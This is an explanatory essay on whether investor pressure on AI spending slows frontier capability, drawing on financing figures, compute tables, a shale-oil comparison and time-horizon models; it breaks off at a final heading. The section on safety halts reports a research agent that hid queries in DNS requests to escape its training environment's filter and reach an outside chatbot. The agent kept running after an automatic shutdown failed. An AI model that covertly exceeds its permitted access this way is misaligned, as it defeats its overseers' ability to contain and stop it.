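# Why investor cost discipline may not slow frontier AI capability

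## What investors ask of AI developers, and what could slow

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them in data centres full of specialised chips that are expensive to buy and run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting that computing power will remain important, and says that hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment depends on that bet.

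During 2026, some of the people funding that bet began to ask when it would pay off. In August, Shaw (2026) raised the same question about the big technology companies' quarterly results in *As AI spend continues to soar*, and in the autumn AI shares fell. Investor cost discipline is pressure from shareholders, lenders and private backers to spend less on AI or to show returns sooner. Some people who worry about AI risk welcome it because they think that if developers have less money, the most advanced systems will improve more slowly and everyone else will have more time to prepare.

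But asking a developer to show returns sooner is different from asking it to spend less, and the developer can try to meet the first request by speeding up. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that summer, largely because OpenAI trailed Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. Those shareholders may well want a better model next quarter more than a smaller training budget.

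### Who pays, and what they can withhold

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that own many data centres. They can spend much of their large earnings from advertising, software and cloud services on chips without asking anyone's permission. They use some of the resulting capacity to train their own models and rent some out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic.

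A shareholder in Alphabet who dislikes its spending on data centres can complain, vote or sell. Voting achieves little at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders hold shares with extra votes. Selling takes no cash out of the company, because another investor buys the shares. A falling share price does make it harder to keep engineers who are paid partly in shares, and it reduces what the company can raise by selling new ones. Managers also tend to own a lot of stock, so a fall reduces their own wealth. These pressures can persuade managers to change a budget but can't force them to, and a determined chief executive with a profitable advertising business can ignore them for quite a while.

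Lenders have more influence over companies that need to borrow, as hyperscalers increasingly do. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports an estimate from the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers will more than double this year to over $305 billion. That is around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. A lender can demand a higher interest rate, ask for collateral, limit further borrowing, or decline to lend again when the old debt falls due. Since a lender gets no share of the profits if a new model is very successful, it will usually prefer a data centre with a paying tenant to one used for research.

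Existing commitments limit how quickly companies can cut spending. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). A company that has signed a long lease on a data centre still owes the rent if its shareholders change their minds, so investor pressure mostly affects future contracts.

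Frontier developers without a profitable parent are in a weaker position because they need outside investors to cover their losses. OpenAI's second-quarter figures imply operating costs of about $19 billion against $6.7 billion of revenue. Private investors can refuse to join the next funding round, join at a lower valuation, or pay in instalments that depend on results, and any money they withhold directly reduces what the developer can spend. Listing on the stock market gives a developer access to many more buyers but also exposes it to many more critics. Ahead of its listing, Anthropic planned super-voting shares for its founders alongside a trust, which Yicai described as a double protection against pressure from public shareholders. This arrangement protects the founders' control, but the company would still need outsiders to choose to buy any new shares it issues.

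Chip makers are unusual investors because they sell to the companies they fund. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has invested in OpenAI. A chip maker can also guarantee a customer's lease or loan, promising to pay if the customer can't, so that the lender charges less. It can withhold chips or guarantees, but it has little reason to press customers to spend less, since every dollar they save on chips is a dollar it doesn't earn. Its guarantees are worth least when many customers need them, because its own cash comes from the same AI boom.

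Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, also finance AI developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for instance, has backed OpenAI. A sovereign fund can wait longer than most private investors, and the government behind it may want more than a financial return, such as data centres on its own soil or early access to models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A state with that stake might increase its funding just as ordinary shareholders lose patience, or it might refuse a financially sound deal for political reasons.

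How much pressure a demand to spend less puts on a company depends on who makes the demand and which company receives it. A hyperscaler with a large surplus can ignore an unhappy shareholder, but a loss-making developer whose backers skip a funding round has perhaps a few quarters to find others.

### The terms of money and of compute

*Capital expenditure* is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft records the purchase as capital expenditure and OpenAI records the rent as a running cost. Investors who push Microsoft to cut capital expenditure therefore also put indirect pressure on OpenAI's supply of computing.

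*Free cash flow* is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion a year after running costs. If it spends $80 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $20 billion, which it can save or hand to shareholders. If it spends $110 billion, its free cash flow is minus $10 billion, and it must draw on savings, borrow, or sell new shares. To borrow or sell shares, it has to ask investors for money, whereas with the smaller budget it only had to inform them of its spending.

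*Cost of capital* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for their money, given the risk. At a cost of capital of 8%, a payment of $100 due in five years is worth about $68 today, but at 15% it is worth about $50. When investors become nervous and the rate rises, a project with distant or speculative returns therefore loses far more of its value than a product already on sale. Frontier research often looks like a project with distant returns, although a developer can argue that next year's customers will go to whoever has the best model.

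On the technical side, *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *Experimental compute* is the computing that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from final training runs and from serving customers. Some of those ideas turn into *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in method that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress gives *effective compute*:

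effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 100 units of compute, and its researchers have since found methods that reach the same result with a third as much. The algorithmic gain is 3, so a new run of 200 units has an effective compute of 600, measured in units of compute used with last year's methods. If investors freeze the budget and the new run gets only 100 units, its effective compute is still 300. Even a run of 50 units has an effective compute of 150, which is 50% more than last year's.

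However, the example assumes the gain of 3. Researchers needed experimental compute to find it, and a developer short of money may cut experiments first. Effective compute also doesn't convert into capability at a fixed rate. Bengio and colleagues point out that part of what a model can do now comes from work after its initial training, including techniques that let the model use more computing power while answering.

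### Four things people call a slowdown

When someone predicts that investors will bring about an AI slowdown, they could have any of four outcomes in mind.

In the most drastic slowdown, a developer stops training more capable models, either temporarily or permanently. This would happen to a company that ran out of money.

A less drastic step is to cut annual spending, for example from $100 billion one year to $80 billion the next. Newspapers often use the same words for slower growth, as when spending rises from $100 billion to $110 billion but analysts had expected $150 billion. Shareholders may welcome that as restraint, even though the company has spent more than ever before.

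In the fourth case, total spending stays the same but the money moves to other uses. A developer might take computing away from a speculative training run and use it to serve paying customers, or the reverse. The money can also go to safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* covered one such shift in August 2026. According to 刘, the figure is based on OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about a fifth as much compute as the model activity it watches. A shareholder who looks only at total spending would not notice such a shift, though it could matter more for the most capable systems than a modest cut.

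When a company's spending grows more slowly, it still spends more each year, and each dollar buys more computing as chips improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys 30% more computing every year, and that investors gradually persuade a company to slow its spending growth from 50% a year to 10%.

| Year | Spending | Growth in spending | Compute bought (year 1 = 100) | Growth in compute bought |
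|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | $150 billion | 50% | 195 | 95% |
| 3 | $180 billion | 20% | 304 | 56% |
| 4 | $198 billion | 10% | 435 | 43% |

Although the investors have won their argument, the company still buys more than four times as much compute in year 4 as it did in year 1. If they then force it to cut spending by 20% in year 5, it spends about $158 billion and buys roughly 452 units, slightly more than the year before. On these assumptions, spending would have to fall by more than 23% in a single year before the company bought less compute than in the previous year. Leaving aside chips that wear out, the company owns 1,034 units by the end of year 4 and could keep using them even if it bought nothing in year 5.

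In the last column, however, growth in compute bought falls from 95% to 43%. If capability depends heavily on that growth, it should improve more slowly too, even as the totals reach new highs. The table's figures are invented, and the real ones could be worse. A shortage of memory chips or grid connections can raise the price of computing, so that a dollar buys less than it does in the table.

### A halt for safety

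In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It did so for security reasons rather than financial ones, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

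*小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), in the Beijing News, reports that OpenAI was training an AI agent to identify an article's author from a blog post and some biographical information. When ordinary searches failed, the agent found that it could hide questions inside requests to the internet's address system, which the training environment did not filter properly, and get answers from a public chatbot outside it. It tested the channel by asking for the capital of France. Monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work as planned and staff were confused about whether to stop, so the run continued for two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand.

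OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models because those were the dangerous ones. A finance director looking for savings would instead start by cutting whatever earns least, which could as easily be the monitoring system that caught the agent as a frontier training run.

The conditions for resuming also differ between a pause for security and a pause for lack of funds. OpenAI resumed after it had investigated and addressed the security gap. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that stopped for lack of funds could resume as soon as it found a lender, even with the same security gap.

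A safety halt can also cost investors money. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up, so every week of delay leaves them less time to earn it back. Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing past 2026, saying that much safety work remained, though 罗 notes that investors were waiting for a chance to cash out. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. An investor who wants returns sooner therefore has a reason to prefer a short safety pause.

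Outsiders struggle to tell the two kinds of halt apart. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. 刘 reports that some readers suspected "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Anthropic met the same suspicion in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing for later stages. If so, the halt would be the fourth outcome, the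 same spending moved to another use. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, and that no incident had forced the decision.

A shortage of money is not meant to make AI safer, so two questions have to be argued separately: whether investor pressure slows the growth of capability and, if it does, whether that makes anyone safer.

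## The view that investors redirect AI spending instead of stopping it

Some people expect AI shares to crash and frontier models to keep improving anyway. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht (2025) argues that a lot of careless investment has been added to sound investment, and that some of the bets contradict each other. For example, investors are paying for a few countries to run AI services for the whole world, and also for every country to have its own data centres. Some investors must lose money even if AI becomes as important as its enthusiasts think. When they sell, nervous holders of other AI shares may sell too.

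Leicht doubts that a crash would hit the biggest developers hardest, because they depend less on any particular version of the future. He grants that their valuations would fall, they would have trouble getting compute and some staff would leave. But many researchers care more about the work than the pay, and investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. "There's no stopping progress toward advanced AI by bursting the bubble," he concludes. He worries instead that a crash would damage the credibility of AI policy.

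He acknowledges that he offers no financial analysis for this. His boldest suggestion is that all the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is arguably on its way already. Nobody can check that, because nobody knows how much compute it would need. OpenAI's losses also count against his view that the biggest developers would not be the worst hit.

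Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defends a narrower claim. A reader had argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, that investment drives both, and that a crash would therefore slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. In a reply that changed the reader's mind, Todd agreed that if investment in compute falls a lot and doesn't recover, progress in capabilities will slow a lot for as long as investment stays low. But he thought that shares could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers' revenues don't swing with the business cycle. He added that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut made today might have no effect for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back.

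Todd made a large concession, though, when he said that his point about shares was stronger when he first made it, because companies now borrow more to pay for compute and their capital expenditure has grown a lot relative to revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) describes companies that used to pay in cash and now borrow to cover the gap between their AI budgets and what they earn. Subhani's *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) reports that Alphabet, one of the richest of them, had a free cash flow of minus $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

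However, investors don't treat all borrowers alike. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (December 2025) described them as leaving infrastructure companies that spent borrowed money while their earnings growth was under pressure, but not every company that spent heavily on AI. So some of the redirection happens between companies, before managers change their budgets.

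### What managers cut first

A manager who has to save money will usually start by cutting what the company would miss least. Suppose investors insist that a developer cut its yearly computing budget of $20 billion by 15%. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars. "Other projects" might be a video generator that few people use.

| Use of compute | Before | Other projects take the whole cut | Other projects take half the cut | Every use shrinks by 15% |
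|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Experiments | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.95 |
| Final training runs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Other projects | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.55 |
| Total | 20.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

If the other projects are worthless, the developer can close them without cutting its frontier work. If half of them are worth keeping, the remaining $1.5 billion in cuts must come from experiments, whose budget falls by 21% to $5.5 billion. But if computing gets cheaper as quickly as in the earlier example, $5.5 billion next year will buy as much as $7.15 billion does now, slightly more than the researchers had before.

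Real developers may have less to discard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on compute for inference (running finished models for users) and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. The estimate draws on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading some of its research costs over.

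*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of the $5 billion went on the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. The paper found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%).

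A 15% cut to OpenAI's 2024 total of $6.8 billion would have saved about $1 billion, roughly twice what the company spent on all its final runs. Cancelling those runs would have saved only half that amount and left OpenAI with no new model to sell. Cutting inference would have meant turning users away. If OpenAI had protected both final runs and inference, the rest of its research and development spending would have had to fall by about 23%, from $4.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

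Even if investors redirect AI spending instead of stopping it, progress could slow later. A developer under pressure could keep releasing better models for a while, and look healthy, while cutting the research needed for later models. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, about $4.1 billion of compute for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, suggest that the same could happen there.

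OpenAI has also shifted compute within its research budget without any demand for cuts. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for GPT-5 in 2025 used less compute than the run for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's yearly research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch thinks competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

Economists have studied how impatient investors affect corporate research, though not in AI. An activist hedge fund buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes, often to free up cash. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?*, compared the targets of such campaigns with similar companies that no fund had targeted. Over the next five years, the targets spent less on research and development but produced at least as many patents as before,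 and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Brav and colleagues found that the gains came mostly in technologies central to each company's business, and mostly at companies whose research had been spread across many fields. The targeted companies also sold patents that had little to do with their expertise. The pattern was much the same where managers had openly fought the fund, which makes it less likely that the managers were already planning the changes.

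A later study measured scientific articles instead of patents, and its results look worse. Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* that companies published 14–20% fewer articles in the five years after a hedge fund targeted them. The drop was sharpest in the most influential journals. Drug companies started as many drug projects as before, but more of the drugs were variations on existing ones. In 2014, the fund Trian Partners attacked research spending at DuPont, the chemical company whose laboratories had produced nylon and Kevlar, and deep cuts followed.

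The two studies are broadly consistent, in that companies under pressure moved from open-ended science towards things they could sell. The effect on frontier AI research therefore depends largely on which of these it resembles. At OpenAI or Anthropic the next model is the product, and investors who want returns have good reason to protect it. A team testing an unproven training method inside a hyperscaler looks more like DuPont's old laboratory. Both studies are also hard to apply to loss-making AI developers, because activists pick mature companies with spare cash.

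Frontier AI takes up a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. Investors could therefore shrink the total considerably without reducing OpenAI's compute, as long as OpenAI could still outbid other users.

### Why no company wants to cut alone

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, written by an investor in an earlier phase of the boom, opens with a thought experiment about someone who is certain that AI will matter as much as the internet and owns the only AI company in the world. That owner would build slowly, waiting for some revenue and using what they learned about cooling in one data centre to change the next. Microsoft, Amazon and Google instead build quickly because each fears that the others will take its cloud customers, and because land, power and labour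 may go to whoever asks first.

In a hypothetical example of this trap, two companies each sell $50 billion of AI services a year, and each could save $20 billion by cutting spending. If only one cuts, it saves $20 billion but loses $30 billion in sales to the other. If its rival cuts first, it does better to keep spending, because it gains $30 billion in sales and gives up only $20 billion in savings. Each company therefore does better to keep spending whatever the other does, even though both would keep their sales and be $20 billion better off if they both cut.

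Executives seem to see their position in much this way. Subhani wrote in November 2026 that the companies weren't giving in to investors because they regard computing capacity as the main source of both capability and competitive advantage. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI systems to do much of the work of building their successors.

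Fear of bankruptcy limits how much AI companies will spend to keep up with rivals. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, quotes Anthropic's Amodei as saying in February 2026 that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company. He was explaining why Anthropic bought less compute than its competitors. By September, Anthropic's prospectus showed a compute bill of $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), and a month later Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals may not cover the same contracts, but neither suggests that Anthropic was holding back much.

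The competitive argument explains why pressure on a single company tends to fail, but it is much weaker when all of them face pressure at once. If lenders raise rates for every AI borrower at the same time, the result is close to the joint spending cut that no company dared to start, and the companies don't have to trust each other to make it. Whether this happens depends on which companies still have cash, because one that can pay for its own chips will see its rivals' trouble as an opportunity.

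### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, doesn't need other shareholders to agree with him. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, states that his holding companies have about 56.1% of the votes and used them to approve a new class of shares by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. The new shares carry no votes, and Meta may use them to raise capital, so outsiders could end up paying for more data centres without gaining any say over them. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out a shareholder proposal for one vote per share, and the proposal puts Zuckerberg's control at more than 61%. He can vote such a proposal down on either figure.

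Alphabet is a closer case. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,868 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 835 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. The Class B shares therefore have about 59% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most but not all of them. They would need about 85% of the Class B shares to have a majority by themselves, and they would have to vote the same way.

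Anthropic divides control differently. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders organised holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest spenders, have no such protection. They give every ordinary share one vote, so a large enough group of unhappy shareholders could in principle replace their directors. Special voting rights also don't protect against pressure from lenders, and more of the hyperscalers now depend on lenders.

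### Chips and buildings already ordered

Todd's point about growth that past investment has paid for depends on the long delay between investment and new models. A company signs contracts for land and power, builds a data center, then waits for chips and installs them. A model trained on those chips may come out a year later. Investor pressure mostly affects future contracts, so new models can keep benefiting from existing contracts for years. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, reports that Meta's AI commitments alone had reached $454.52 billion by October.

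Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic rents capacity in two groups of data centres from SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that either side can cancel the contract. Commitments also depend on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to bring in enough to cover $800 billion of commitments. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and may well manage, but it needs the growth it expects. If a customer defaults, somebody else will use the chips, possibly for something other than frontier research.

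A commenter in one forum discussion of a possible AI bubble estimated that a crash might reduce training compute for models in 2031 to as little as a third of an optimistic projection. That projection had training compute growing 200 to 400 times from the models then in use, so a third of it would still be growth of roughly 70 to 130 times.

To turn a threefold shortfall into a delay, one asks how long compute takes to triple:

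delay in years = log 3 ÷ log (yearly growth factor)

Subhani cites an Epoch estimate that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, a threefold shortfall in compute equals about 11 months of growth. If compute in the largest training runs grows faster than the total, say fivefold a year, the same shortfall equals about 8 months.

These delays are small, and people who hold the redirection view could fairly cite them. But the delays are this small only if compute would otherwise have kept growing at the boom's pace until 2031. The same commenter expected growth to slow sharply around then, until compute for training grew little faster than chips improved. If the yearly gain is only 30%, a threefold shortfall takes more than four years to make up. The estimate is also one person's judgement about the size of a crash that hasn't happened,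 and it covers only compute, one of several things that capability depends on.

### Meta after October 2022

Meta faced an investor revolt in October 2022. Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capital expenditure to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for virtual worlds. Later that week, on 26 October, Meta said capital expenditure would instead rise to between $34 billion and $39 billion the next year, with AI capacity accounting for nearly all of the increase. Its operating margin had fallen from 36% to 20% in a year. The shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day.

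Meta, whose Reality Labs division builds the metaverse, announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of the year | 86,482 | 67,317 | 74,067 |
| Capital expenditure | $32.0 billion | $28.1 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Research and development | $35.3 billion | $38.5 billion | $43.9 billion |
| Operating loss at Reality Labs | $13.7 billion | $16.1 billion | $17.7 billion |

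Meta's response to the investors is a clear example of redirection. It made the job cuts they wanted, and its capital expenditure fell by 12% for a year before rising by 40%. It conceded nothing on the metaverse, which suggests how much control its founder has. Meta doesn't publish its AI spending separately, but in July 2023 it attributed its lower forecast for capital expenditure partly to savings on non-AI servers and partly to deliveries that had slipped into 2024. Zuckerberg had called AI the company's largest single investment that March, and Meta released two generations of its Llama models during the year.

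In 2022, however, Meta had much besides AI to cut. It had hired heavily during the pandemic, and AI was still a modest part of its costs. It paid for its data centres out of its own earnings, and advertising recovered so quickly that investors forgave it within months. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) again reported an operating margin of 20%, down from 40% a year earlier. This time costs had grown by 68%, and much of its spending is on AI. If Meta made similar cuts again, it would have less to remove before it had to cut spending on its models.

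### US shale oil

For much of the 2010s, shale producers drilled with other people's money, and they raised output enormously while making their investors very little. Around 2019 investors lost patience and began to insist that companies spend no more than they earned and pay out some of what was left. The output figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration and cover all US crude oil, most of which is from shale. The rig counts are rounded and come from the oil services company Baker Hughes.

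| Year | Output (million barrels a day) | Change on the year before | Oil rigs at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11.0 | +1.6 | 885 |
| 2019 | 12.3 | +1.3 | 675 |
| 2020 | 11.3 | −1.0 | 265 |
| 2021 | 11.3 | 0 | 480 |
| 2022 | 11.9 | +0.6 | 620 |
| 2023 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 500 |
| 2024 | 13.2 | +0.3 | 480 |

The top and bottom rows alone show output up by a fifth with little more than half the rigs. Producers drilled longer wells, worked faster and concentrated on their best land. They also completed wells they had drilled earlier but left unfinished, much as a data centre ordered in a boom can open in a slump. Stronger companies bought weaker ones. ExxonMobil agreed to pay almost $60 billion for Pioneer, a leading shale producer, and the Energy Information Administration counted $234 billion of mergers and acquisitions among oil and gas producers in 2023.

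The middle rows fit the redirection view less well. The pandemic explains 2020, when demand for oil collapsed, but it explains 2021 and 2022 much less well. Prices had recovered strongly by then, and in earlier years producers would have responded with a drilling boom. Instead, output didn't grow in 2021 and didn't pass its 2019 level until 2023. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil executives in early 2022 what was holding back listed producers, 59% chose investor pressure to maintain capital discipline. Investors who wanted their money back seem to have slowed an entire industry for a couple of years, even as it became more efficient.

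Two differences between shale oil and AI suggest that investor discipline would restrain AI less than it restrained shale, and a third suggests the opposite. First, a shale well loses most of its flow within a few years, so a company that stops drilling soon has less to sell. A trained model works as well in its third year as in its first, so withholding money reduces AI capability less. Second, a barrel of oil is worth the same whoever pumps it, so a shale company that held back lost some volume but kept its place in the market. Holding back would be harder for an AI developer, whose customers can leave for a better model. Third, shale producers could cover their costs with revenue from existing wells, but OpenAI, at its current losses, would have to cut far more than its spending on growth to do the same.

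## The view that less money means slower capability

Shale investors slowed drilling by refusing to pay for more wells. People who expect something similar in AI point out that money has bought much of its recent progress. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute in 2030 as in 2025. When they wrote, computing for the biggest training runs cost around $500 million, and the next generation was projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut this spending sharply if it fails to bring in revenue. Growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

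Their report includes scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In one, progress stalls, and a significant drop in AI investment is one of the possible causes. In a milder scenario, progress continues more slowly, partly because investors see lower returns.

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, says that compute will probably keep growing at its present rate until 2030. But it lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might slow, and calls future investment the largest uncertainty. Since 2018, most of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips at once, rather than from better chips or longer runs. The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5 times a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has improved only about 1.3 times a year. Developers can get better chips by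 waiting, but they have to spend more to use more chips at once.

The same forecasters suggest that in a downturn, companies might stop buying compute for training and focus on serving their existing models. This would also redirect resources, but away from advancing the frontier.

### How compute turns into longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a shortage of compute would slow AI progress. It measures capability by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

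The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, produces these measurements. It pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

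From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues explain this with two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the algorithmic gain. F can be any smooth function. The other equation, which economists use to describe how research produces ideas, gives the speed at which A improves:

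yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, and λ and β are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by A shows that the *percentage* growth in A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments speed up progress, but as the algorithms get better, each further 10% takes more experiments to find. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising and its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero. A can grow at a steady rate only if E grows quickly enough to compensate:

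growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Because both the time horizon and compute had grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that γ was constant too. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

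With γ estimated at 0.454, ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95. With these values, if both kinds of compute triple every year, the algorithmic gain grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute 8.5-fold, and the time horizon 2.6-fold. If investors slow the growth of compute so that it takes two years to triple, the time horizon also takes two years to grow 2.6-fold.

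In this model, a larger budget therefore pays for both a larger training run and the experiments that let the developer get more from each run. A developer that protects its final runs by cutting experiments, as OpenAI might have done with its 2024 budget, would still slow down.

As an example of what this means in practice, suppose that a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. There are about 21 working days in a month, so a model that can do one-day tasks needs a time horizon 21 times as long to do one-month tasks. That is about 4.4 doublings:

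at 7 months each: 4.4 × 7 ≈ 31 months

at 14 months each: 4.4 × 14 ≈ 61 months

One-month tasks would arrive about two and a half years later than they otherwise would.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their time horizons should come mainly from compute. They plotted time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales and fitted lines with the same slope but a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute at every size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

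The fit is good, but it rests on 30 data points from only two families. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them with METR's tasks, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only the first equation, not the more disputed half of the argument, that fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress.

The lines also flatten slightly at the largest sizes. If that reflects diminishing returns, a shortage of compute would slow progress more than the main forecast implies, because developers would need ever more compute for each further gain. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the second equation had a small opposite effect, so that halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of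 50%.

### The forecast for OpenAI, a year later

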